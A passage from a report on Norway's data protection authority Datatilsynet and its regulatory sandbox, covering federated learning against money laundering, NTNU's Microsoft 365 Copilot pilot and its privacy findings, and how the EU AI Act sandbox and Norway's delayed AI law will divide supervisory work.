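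Datatilsynet examined a related danger, the *model inversion attack*, in which someone uses access to a trained model to reconstruct data it was trained on. Its summary of the project, *Finterai*, describes the risk as low but difficult to evaluate. That difficulty makes the low rating less certain, so a bank would want to test its own model for leaks before relying on a general judgement.

Federated learning also does not automatically reduce how much data banks collect. A shared model works most easily if every bank supplies the same categories of information, but the money-laundering rules require banks to collect more or less about their customers depending on the risk. A bank with low-risk customers might therefore collect extra data just to take part. This would conflict with the GDPR's principle of *data minimisation*, which limits processing to the data needed for its purpose. Datatilsynet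 thought the banks might be able to agree on some common categories, but recommended a system that let them obtain personal data only once they knew they would use it.

Datatilsynet concluded that the banks would be the controllers. Finterai would probably be their processor, monitoring the models for vulnerabilities and ensuring that they contained no personal data. Datatilsynet said a final answer would require a closer look at the facts. The solution would rely heavily on cloud services, which would also require security expertise, while each bank could use its own resources to protect its part of the system.

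Banks elsewhere have since tested federated learning on payment fraud. Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, three large banks and the security company DeepTempo, describe such a system in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*. J.P. Morgan, one of the banks, reports that the proof of concept detected fraud almost as well as a system trained on pooled data. The banks encrypted the model updates they exchanged, which protects the updates in transit but does not by itself prevent the finished model from leaking information about its training data.

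Norway's SpareBank 1 alliance already benefits from a machine-learning model that its member banks share, according to seminar slides in Norsk Regnesentral's *Datadrevet antihvitvasking og svindeldeteksjon* (2026). The slides also describe the lack of open datasets as an obstacle to research. Many researchers use synthetic data instead, and it is unclear how well their results apply to real banks.

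### NTNU and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When a user gives it an instruction, it searches the documents, emails, chats and calendar entries the user can access. It adds relevant material to the instruction, and a language model then writes an answer. This technique, called *retrieval-augmented generation*, lets the assistant use an organisation's own information without retraining the model.

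NTNU, a university with about 9,000 employees and 43,000 students, ran a pilot to find out whether it was ready for Copilot. It tried the tool on three tasks that other public bodies also have: gathering material and drafting text at the start of a study, writing minutes of meetings, and handling cases by email. For the legal analysis, Datatilsynet narrowed the email task to an employee checking whether an application for a master's programme was complete and then replying to the applicant.

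NTNU published its findings in June 2024 in *Pilotere Copilot for Microsoft 365*. According to the report, the university wrote as much of it as possible with Copilot tools and had people check the text. Datatilsynet's exit report, *Copilot med personvernbriller på*, followed in November 2024. As far as Datatilsynet knew, no other supervisory authority had yet assessed the product against data protection law.

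#### Old mistakes become easier to find

Copilot has the same access rights as its user, but many employees can open files that they have no reason to see and do not know exist. Finding such files used to take patience and luck, and with Copilot it can take seconds.

Datatilsynet used an incident at the University of Oslo to explain the problem. The university had left job applicants' CVs and the hiring committee's assessments open to all its employees. In its defence, it said that an employee would have had to search for the files or come across them by chance. That argument usually carries some weight when an authority considers whether a breach has affected anyone, but it carries much less at an organisation with Copilot, because the assistant can bring up the same files in response to an innocent question. In Datatilsynet's experience, breaches like the university's are very common.

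NTNU found that it could exclude some sources, such as Teams chats, but could not turn off Copilot's access to a user's mailbox. Mailboxes contain all kinds of information that people sent for other purposes, and nobody has a full overview of it. An employee who asks for help with a report could therefore get an answer that draws on a colleague's email about something private. Datatilsynet thought that Microsoft should let customers turn off Copilot's access to email.

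The authority wanted organisations to have "orden i eget hus" (their own house in order) before they turned on Copilot. They should know what information they hold, limit access to employees who need it, and label documents that contain sensitive personal data. They also need an up-to-date record of how they process personal data. These duties existed before Copilot, but neglecting them is more dangerous when an organisation uses it.

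#### Assess the task instead of the tool

NTNU had written a general DPIA for "M365 Copilot in operation", with legitimate interest as the legal basis. Datatilsynet found that this did not meet the GDPR's requirements. Copilot is a means of processing data, and an organisation can use it for many purposes, each of which needs its own legal basis. The general document was still useful background, and its 41 suggested safeguards could go into later assessments.

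The authority recommended choosing one task at a time and describing what happens to personal data between the user's instruction and Copilot's answer. The organisation can then compare this with how it did the task before. For instance, minutes of an internal meeting used to contain the participants' names and roles and a summary of what they said. With Copilot, the organisation also records their voices, makes a transcript and may search related documents. Depending on the settings, it may record who spoke and for how long.

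The change can be greater for a task that seemed to involve no personal data. An employee may start a study without using personal data, but Copilot can bring in information about colleagues from nearby emails and calendar entries, which can amount to an entirely new form of processing.

Once it knows what has changed, the organisation must assess whether the processing is necessary. It should consider how much better Copilot serves the purpose, how much more it intrudes on people's privacy, and whether another method would work about as well. If the processing is not necessary even with safeguards, the organisation cannot use Copilot for it. One DPIA can cover several similar tasks, but an organisation with hundreds of activities could still have a lot of work to do. Datatilsynet therefore thought it would rarely be responsible or lawful to turn on Copilot for everyone at once.

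#### Limits on use

Datatilsynet accepted that Norwegian organisations could use Copilot, "but not for everyone and not for everything". It advised them to begin with selected roles and suitable tasks, test the tool and check the quality of its answers regularly. It also recommended considering narrower products, such as a transcription tool or a chatbot that searches only approved documents.

Tasks that are mainly about people are generally unsuitable, especially personnel matters and the exercise of official authority, where errors can have serious consequences. A language model can write a convincing but false statement about someone, and the employee who reads it may not have the time or information to spot the mistake. NTNU also found that users could ask Copilot to assess a colleague's behaviour and performance. Datatilsynet thought this use would hardly ever have a valid legal basis.

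Consent would rarely solve these problems. Employees may not feel free to refuse their employer. A person can also consent only to the use of their own data, while Copilot may draw on information about many other people. Organisations should instead tell people clearly when and why they use the tool, and label the text it generates.

The assistant also creates a privacy risk for its users. It stores their instructions and its answers in a log that administrators can search, and the log can reveal a lot about someone's working day. Norwegian rules on employers' access to email forbid monitoring employees' use of electronic equipment, except to run the network or investigate security breaches. Datatilsynet thought the ban probably covered the log. The exception for running the network might apply if NTNU used the log to check that the service worked properly, but the university would have to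 define that purpose and keep to it.

Instructions to employees are not enough, because in practice each user decides what Copilot does with personal data every time they write a prompt. NTNU, which had about 70,000 user accounts, called it "utopian" to expect everyone to follow the procedures. An organisation therefore has to check afterwards how Copilot was actually used, and those checks need their own legal basis.

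#### What NTNU decided

NTNU decided to introduce the tool gradually, starting with selected roles, rather than roll it out fully, partly because it did not think its information was in good enough order. This is a good result for the sandbox if the aim is sound decisions rather than rapid adoption, although NTNU had reached much of its conclusion through its own pilot.

The university has remained cautious about Microsoft's products. NTNU's guidance page *Copilot* covers Copilot Chat, a more limited chatbot that employees and students can use with their university accounts. Since 19 March 2026, employees have had access to it only through Teams, because Microsoft was expanding the chatbot's functions in Outlook and NTNU wanted to assess privacy and security before allowing them.

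Employees may use the chatbot for internal documents, but they should avoid entering names and other direct personal data and may not use it to process student or employee cases. Only operations and security staff in NTNU's IT department can access the log, for purposes such as troubleshooting and handling security incidents. The university does not use it to check up on individuals or investigate cheating. Deleted conversations leave the mailbox permanently after 30 days but can remain in backups for up to six months.

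### Reuse by other organisations

The county authority in western Norway, Vestland fylkeskommune (2025), was also studying Copilot. It had close contact with NTNU during the sandbox project and thanked the university for sharing information. The county's DPIA (Vestland fylkeskommune, 2025) contains a checklist covering what a unit will use Copilot for, what problem this will solve, and who will keep the assessment up to date. The checklist is closer to the task-by-task method that Datatilsynet recommended than NTNU's first assessment was.

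Universities that want the same product could still each repeat much of the work. In a written submission to a committee on AI in higher education, Datatilsynet suggested coordinating DPIAs for digital tools that several institutions use. A shared assessment could describe the product and its common risks, but each institution would have to add its own tasks and access rights, as these determine what Copilot can find.

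The advice is less useful where the safeguard depends on the supplier. Datatilsynet said it expected suppliers to take customers' concerns seriously, but it had no agreement with Microsoft to change Copilot. Meanwhile, it suggested teaching employees to word their instructions to narrow a search, and encrypting files that Copilot should not use. It did not know whether careful wording would fully satisfy the data minimisation requirement. It also had no definitive answer on how to stop Copilot from using data for purposes incompatible with the original one.

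In this project, Datatilsynet and NTNU did not assess special categories of personal data, transfers to countries outside the EEA, or Microsoft's role under the GDPR. A hospital or welfare office would need answers on all three before relying on the report for its own use of Copilot. The website is also worth checking, since Datatilsynet may revise its advice there and the PDF contains only the November 2024 version.

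## Influence on other regulators and the role under the EU AI Act

Datatilsynet was one of the first data protection authorities in Europe to open a sandbox, and authorities in other countries have since taken an interest in its experience, though this does not show that they copied it. The EU's AI Act will probably affect Datatilsynet's sandbox more than this interest has, because the Act requires every member state to have an AI sandbox and Norway is placing its own in a different agency.

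### Contacts and resemblances

In 2025, the sandbox team at IMY, the Swedish data protection authority, visited Datatilsynet to share experiences and discuss future cooperation. Datatilsynet also gave presentations that year to Latvian government officials and the Croatian data protection authority, among others. The presentations covered Datatilsynet's sandbox and the one Norway was preparing under the AI Act. Datatilsynet lists these contacts in its annual report but does not describe any effect on the other countries' schemes.

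Datatilsynet also meets the other Nordic authorities every year. In 2025 it took part in about 150 meetings of the European Data Protection Board, where it has the same standing as the EU authorities but cannot vote. It also belongs to a subgroup on sandboxes under the AI Board, where EU countries coordinate how they apply the AI Act. The government lists these forums in its report to Parliament, Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Datatilsynets og Personvernnemndas årsrapportar for 2025* (2026), and thinks the work in the Data Protection Board gives Datatilsynet good opportunities to influence privacy policy in Europe. The subgroup is the most obvious place for Datatilsynet to share its sandbox experience with other countries, although membership alone does not show what it has contributed.

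Sweden's sandbox is much like Norway's. IMY runs it, helps innovation projects with data protection questions and publishes its conclusions. The first project, in 2022 and 2023, examined federated learning, which Datatilsynet had already worked on with Finterai. Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital wanted to use the technique on their patients' data. IMY could have learned from Norway's public reports, but the 2025 visit came too late to have influenced the Swedish sandbox's original design.

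The Danish sandbox differs more from Norway's. Denmark's data protection authority, also called Datatilsynet, has run it with the Danish Agency for Digital Government since 2024. It accepts only AI projects, and the Danish authorities share the lessons publicly, as the Norwegian authority does. The sandbox started with the GDPR while preparing to cover the AI Act as well, so Denmark has one scheme for data protection and AI regulation, while Norway will have two.

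Swedish public bodies have also tested an AI regulatory sandbox separate from IMY's. eSam, a group of agencies that cooperate on digitalisation, published the final report on that pilot, *AI-regulatorisk sandlåda* (2026).

These similarities are weak evidence of Norwegian influence because the British ICO had a sandbox before any of the Nordic authorities, and they could all have learned from it. Norway is also unlikely to have inspired the sandbox rules in the AI Act, because the European Commission included sandboxes in its proposal of April 2021, only a month after Datatilsynet's first projects started. Norwegian experience could have influenced the three years of negotiations that followed, but Norway had no vote in them.

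*Sandkasser etter KI-forordningen*, Schultz's slides from the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency (Digdir), shows that the agency also took note of work in Lithuania, the Netherlands and Luxembourg while planning the new sandbox. Norway is one of several countries that run sandboxes, and the documented contacts suggest only that other authorities wanted to hear about Datatilsynet's experience and that Datatilsynet exchanges ideas with them.

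### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems in fields such as health, education, recruitment and justice. For chatbots and some other systems, it mainly requires openness about the use of AI. Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the *provider*, the organisation that develops or commissions a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name.

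Every EU country must have at least one AI sandbox, which it can set up jointly with other countries. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but an EU simplification package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved it to 2 August 2027. The package passed on 29 June 2026 and took effect on 27 July, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The EU encourages countries to run pilot projects before they have formally appointed the authorities that will supervise the AI Act.

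The AI Act sandbox has a wider legal scope than Datatilsynet's but is for a narrower group of organisations:

| | Datatilsynet's sandbox | The AI Act sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Host in Norway | Datatilsynet | KI Norge, a national AI centre inside Digdir |
| Subject | Data protection, with or without AI | The AI Act and other relevant law, including risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Participants | Organisations that develop or use technology | Providers whose AI systems are not yet on the market or in use |
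| Activity | Workshops and legal guidance | Guidance, development, training and testing under supervision |
| Exit report | Datatilsynet publishes it | The authority publishes it only if the participant agrees |

The different rules on publication could make the new sandbox less useful to outsiders. A start-up may not want competitors to read about its design, and if it refuses to publish, nobody else learns from the advice it received. But the exit report is more useful to the participant, because it has a formal role that Datatilsynet's reports lack. A provider can use it to help show that its system meets the act's requirements, and the bodies that check this must take it into account in the provider's favour.

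#### Protection from fines

Datatilsynet does not promise immunity to participants in its own sandbox. In a sandbox under the AI Act, by contrast, the authorities may not fine a participant for breaking the act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith. This protection can also cover other laws. Under the same conditions, Datatilsynet cannot fine a participant for a GDPR breach if it actively helps supervise the project and advises the participant on complying with the GDPR.

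The exemption, a word Schultz puts in quotation marks, is limited. Participants must still follow the law and compensate anyone their experiments harm, and they lose their protection if they ignore the authorities' advice. The authorities can also order changes, or stop the testing if a serious risk cannot be reduced enough.

This could reassure companies that hesitate to contact Datatilsynet for fear of an inspection. But if Datatilsynet overlooks a privacy problem in the new sandbox, it may be unable to fine a company that followed the authority's advice.

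#### Reuse of personal data

Article 59 of the AI Act addresses a problem that stopped several of Datatilsynet's participants. It lets participants in an AI Act sandbox develop, train and test certain systems on personal data that someone lawfully collected for another purpose. The system must serve a substantial public interest in one of five areas:

- public safety and public health
- the environment and climate
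- sustainable energy
- transport, critical infrastructure and networks
- the quality and efficiency of public administration and services

The participant must need the personal data to meet the act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymised or synthetic data must be insufficient. It must keep the data in a separate, protected environment and delete them when the project or the storage period ends. It may not share personal data created in the sandbox with anyone outside. The work may not lead to decisions that affect the people whose data it involves.

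NAV lacked a clear legal basis for training its sick-leave model. If such a model counts as high-risk, NAV might be able to develop it under Article 59, since better public services are one of the listed aims. Article 59 would not let NAV use the finished model on people currently on sick leave, but Datatilsynet objected mainly to the model's development, so the sandbox might remove the main obstacle.

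PrevBOT, the proposed tool against online grooming, would get less help. To process personal data in the sandbox to prevent or investigate crime, law enforcement authorities need a specific provision in national or EU law in addition to meeting the other conditions. The government's proposed rules on testing and development in the police would therefore still matter. The savings banks in Eika Gruppen would also still need an exception to their duty of confidentiality before sharing customer data.

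Another rule in the AI Act could have helped Ahus and NAV check their models for discrimination. It allows developers of high-risk systems, inside or outside the sandbox, to process special categories of personal data under strict conditions to find and correct bias. It does not cover every characteristic a hospital might want to compare, because some, such as sex and age, are not special categories under the GDPR.

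### Norway's division of work

In March 2025, the Norwegian government announced its plan for supervising AI, and it gave the agencies their assignments that summer. The 27 June supplement to *Tildelingsbrev Datatilsynet 2025* (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2025) makes Nkom, the Norwegian Communications Authority, the coordinating supervisor and Norway's contact point with the EU. KI Norge hosts the AI Act sandbox. Datatilsynet joins projects that involve personal data and monitors how the AI systems handle that data.

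The AI Act requires the data protection authority to be involved in such projects, so Norway had to include Datatilsynet. It could also have made Datatilsynet the host, since the authority already had several years' experience with a sandbox. But many of the questions in the new sandbox will have little to do with privacy. A company developing AI to control a power grid, for instance, may mainly need advice on safety and technical documentation. There is therefore a good case for a host with a broader remit, provided that KI Norge can draw on Datatilsynet's staff and experience.

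The ministry told the three agencies to design the sandbox together. Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Tildelingsbrev 2025* gave Digdir the same assignment and assigned it to lead the work. The agencies had until 10 September 2025 to deliver a final plan for setting up the sandbox, and until 14 November to propose how to organise and run it. The ministry wanted all three agencies to take part in the decision-making, and it wanted the sandbox to benefit start-ups and small and medium-sized companies in particular. By the end of the year, the agencies had prepared a plan and signed a cooperation agreement.

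Joint decisions will have limits because Datatilsynet must be independent when it applies the GDPR. Digdir and Nkom cannot outvote it on whether a project has a legal basis. An applicant might satisfy KI Norge that its system is promising and Nkom that it meets the AI Act, but still learn from Datatilsynet that it may not use the data. Although this would frustrate the applicant, it would be better to find out before launch than after.

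#### Who gives advice about what

The agencies also had to divide ordinary guidance on AI among themselves, and Nkom led this work. Nkom advises on the AI Act and is responsible for its consistent interpretation in Norway. KI Norge promotes responsible innovation and use. Datatilsynet continues to advise on data protection.

These subjects overlap in practice. A municipality that wants to buy a system for ranking job applicants may ask KI Norge how to plan the purchase, Nkom whether the system is high-risk, and Datatilsynet whether it can lawfully process the applications. The answers can affect one another, because a safeguard under the AI Act may require the municipality to log more personal data. Other bodies also publish guidance, such as *KI-forordningen kort fortalt* (Tranvik, Gaustad et al., 2026), which explains the act to universities and researchers.

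#### Datatilsynet's supervisory tasks

Norway's planned AI law, KI-loven, would make the AI Act part of Norwegian law, and the government has confirmed that it will give Datatilsynet new tasks. The Act requires the data protection authority, or another body with the same guarantees of independence, to supervise high-risk systems in law enforcement, migration, border control, the courts and elections. Datatilsynet is the obvious candidate in Norway. A tool like PrevBOT could then be supervised under both data protection law and the AI Act, depending on how the police used it.

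The first consultation on KI-loven, in which the ministry asked eight questions, also covered the supervision model. Juristforbundet, the Norwegian lawyers' association, called for strong and independent supervision. It also wanted the government to prepare a white paper on law and digitalisation, so that KI-loven would be part of a wider strategy.

Datatilsynet will have difficulty taking on new duties. In its annual report, the authority warned that it could not carry out its existing mission in a fully responsible way through greater efficiency alone.

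#### Two sandboxes side by side

Datatilsynet is continuing its own sandbox, which it planned to develop further in 2026, and expects the two schemes to benefit from each other. For example, it has been working with the Directorate of Health on how AI systems that involve health information can give people quick and reliable answers about health. Datatilsynet can answer the privacy questions such a project raises, but a developer may also need to know whether the system is high-risk under the AI Act.

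Several earlier projects would not have suited the new sandbox. NTNU wanted to use Copilot, which Microsoft developed and sold. Banks that share information about fraud might not use AI at all. EKG AI would have been a better candidate, since Ahus was developing its own medical system and wanted to put it into use. The hospital's questions about discrimination, safety and personal data would all have belonged in the same project.

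### The delayed Norwegian law

The government sent its draft of KI-loven out for consultation in the summer of 2025, aiming to present a bill the following spring and have the law in force from late summer 2026, but it missed both dates. On 2 August 2026, Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026) reported that, according to Karianne Tung, then the minister of digitalisation, the government would hold a consultation in the autumn on the changes in the EU's simplification package and hoped to present a bill in spring 2027. This depended partly on negotiations with the EU over how to adapt the act and include it in the EEA Agreement.

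The consultation opened on 30 October, under Tung's successor, Torgeir Micaelsen. *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026) reports that Micaelsen expects the changes to give businesses simpler requirements and more opportunities to test products. According to the ministry's consultation paper, the EU had delayed some requirements because technical standards, guidance and national supervision were taking longer than expected.

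An EU law can apply in Norway only after Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein agree with the EU to include it in the EEA Agreement, possibly with adaptations. According to Europalov, Norway's approval of the AI Act will also need a reservation under Article 103 of the agreement, which means that Parliament must consent before Norway is bound. In June 2026 it was still unclear when the act would enter the agreement, so the bill planned for spring 2027 could be delayed again even if the ministry finishes its work on time.

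Despite the delay, the GDPR, the Penal Code and copyright law still apply to AI in Norway, and Norwegian companies have to follow the AI Act if their systems are for use in the EU. But the duty to label deepfakes, which began to apply in the EU on 2 August 2026, is not yet in force in Norway. Neither is the ban on using AI to interpret employees' emotions, which will come to Norway with some exceptions, according to *Nye KI-regler* (Funderud, 2026). Until the ban takes effect, Datatilsynet would have to judge such monitoring mainly by the GDPR and the rules on privacy at work.

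The AI Act sandbox was also still being set up in March 2026, according to Datatilsynet, and KI Norge does not appear to have admitted any participants since. KI Norge could run a pilot and give advice before KI-loven is in force. But it could not yet offer the AI Act's special permission to reuse personal data, and Datatilsynet could still fine participants under the GDPR.

KI Norge may get more money in 2027, as the government has proposed NOK 45.1 million for it (Ruud, 2026). This includes NOK 30 million for work on AI safety, such as evaluating models and advising on which ones suit different purposes. In the opinion piece *Hva skal KI Norge kunne vise til om tre år, Micaelsen?* (26 November), Ruud, who runs the company PowerAI, asks the government to explain what municipalities and businesses will get from KI Norge that they cannot easily get today.

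Ruud suggests that if twenty municipalities are considering similar systems, KI Norge could investigate a weakness thoroughly once and save the other nineteen the work. This is close to the idea behind Datatilsynet's exit reports. He would judge the result by whether the advice arrived before the municipalities bought anything and whether they changed their demands to suppliers. He also points out that KI Norge is supposed to get more organisations to use AI while assessing its risks, and asks whether the minister would count it as a success if ten municipalities decided against a purchase on KI Norge's advice.
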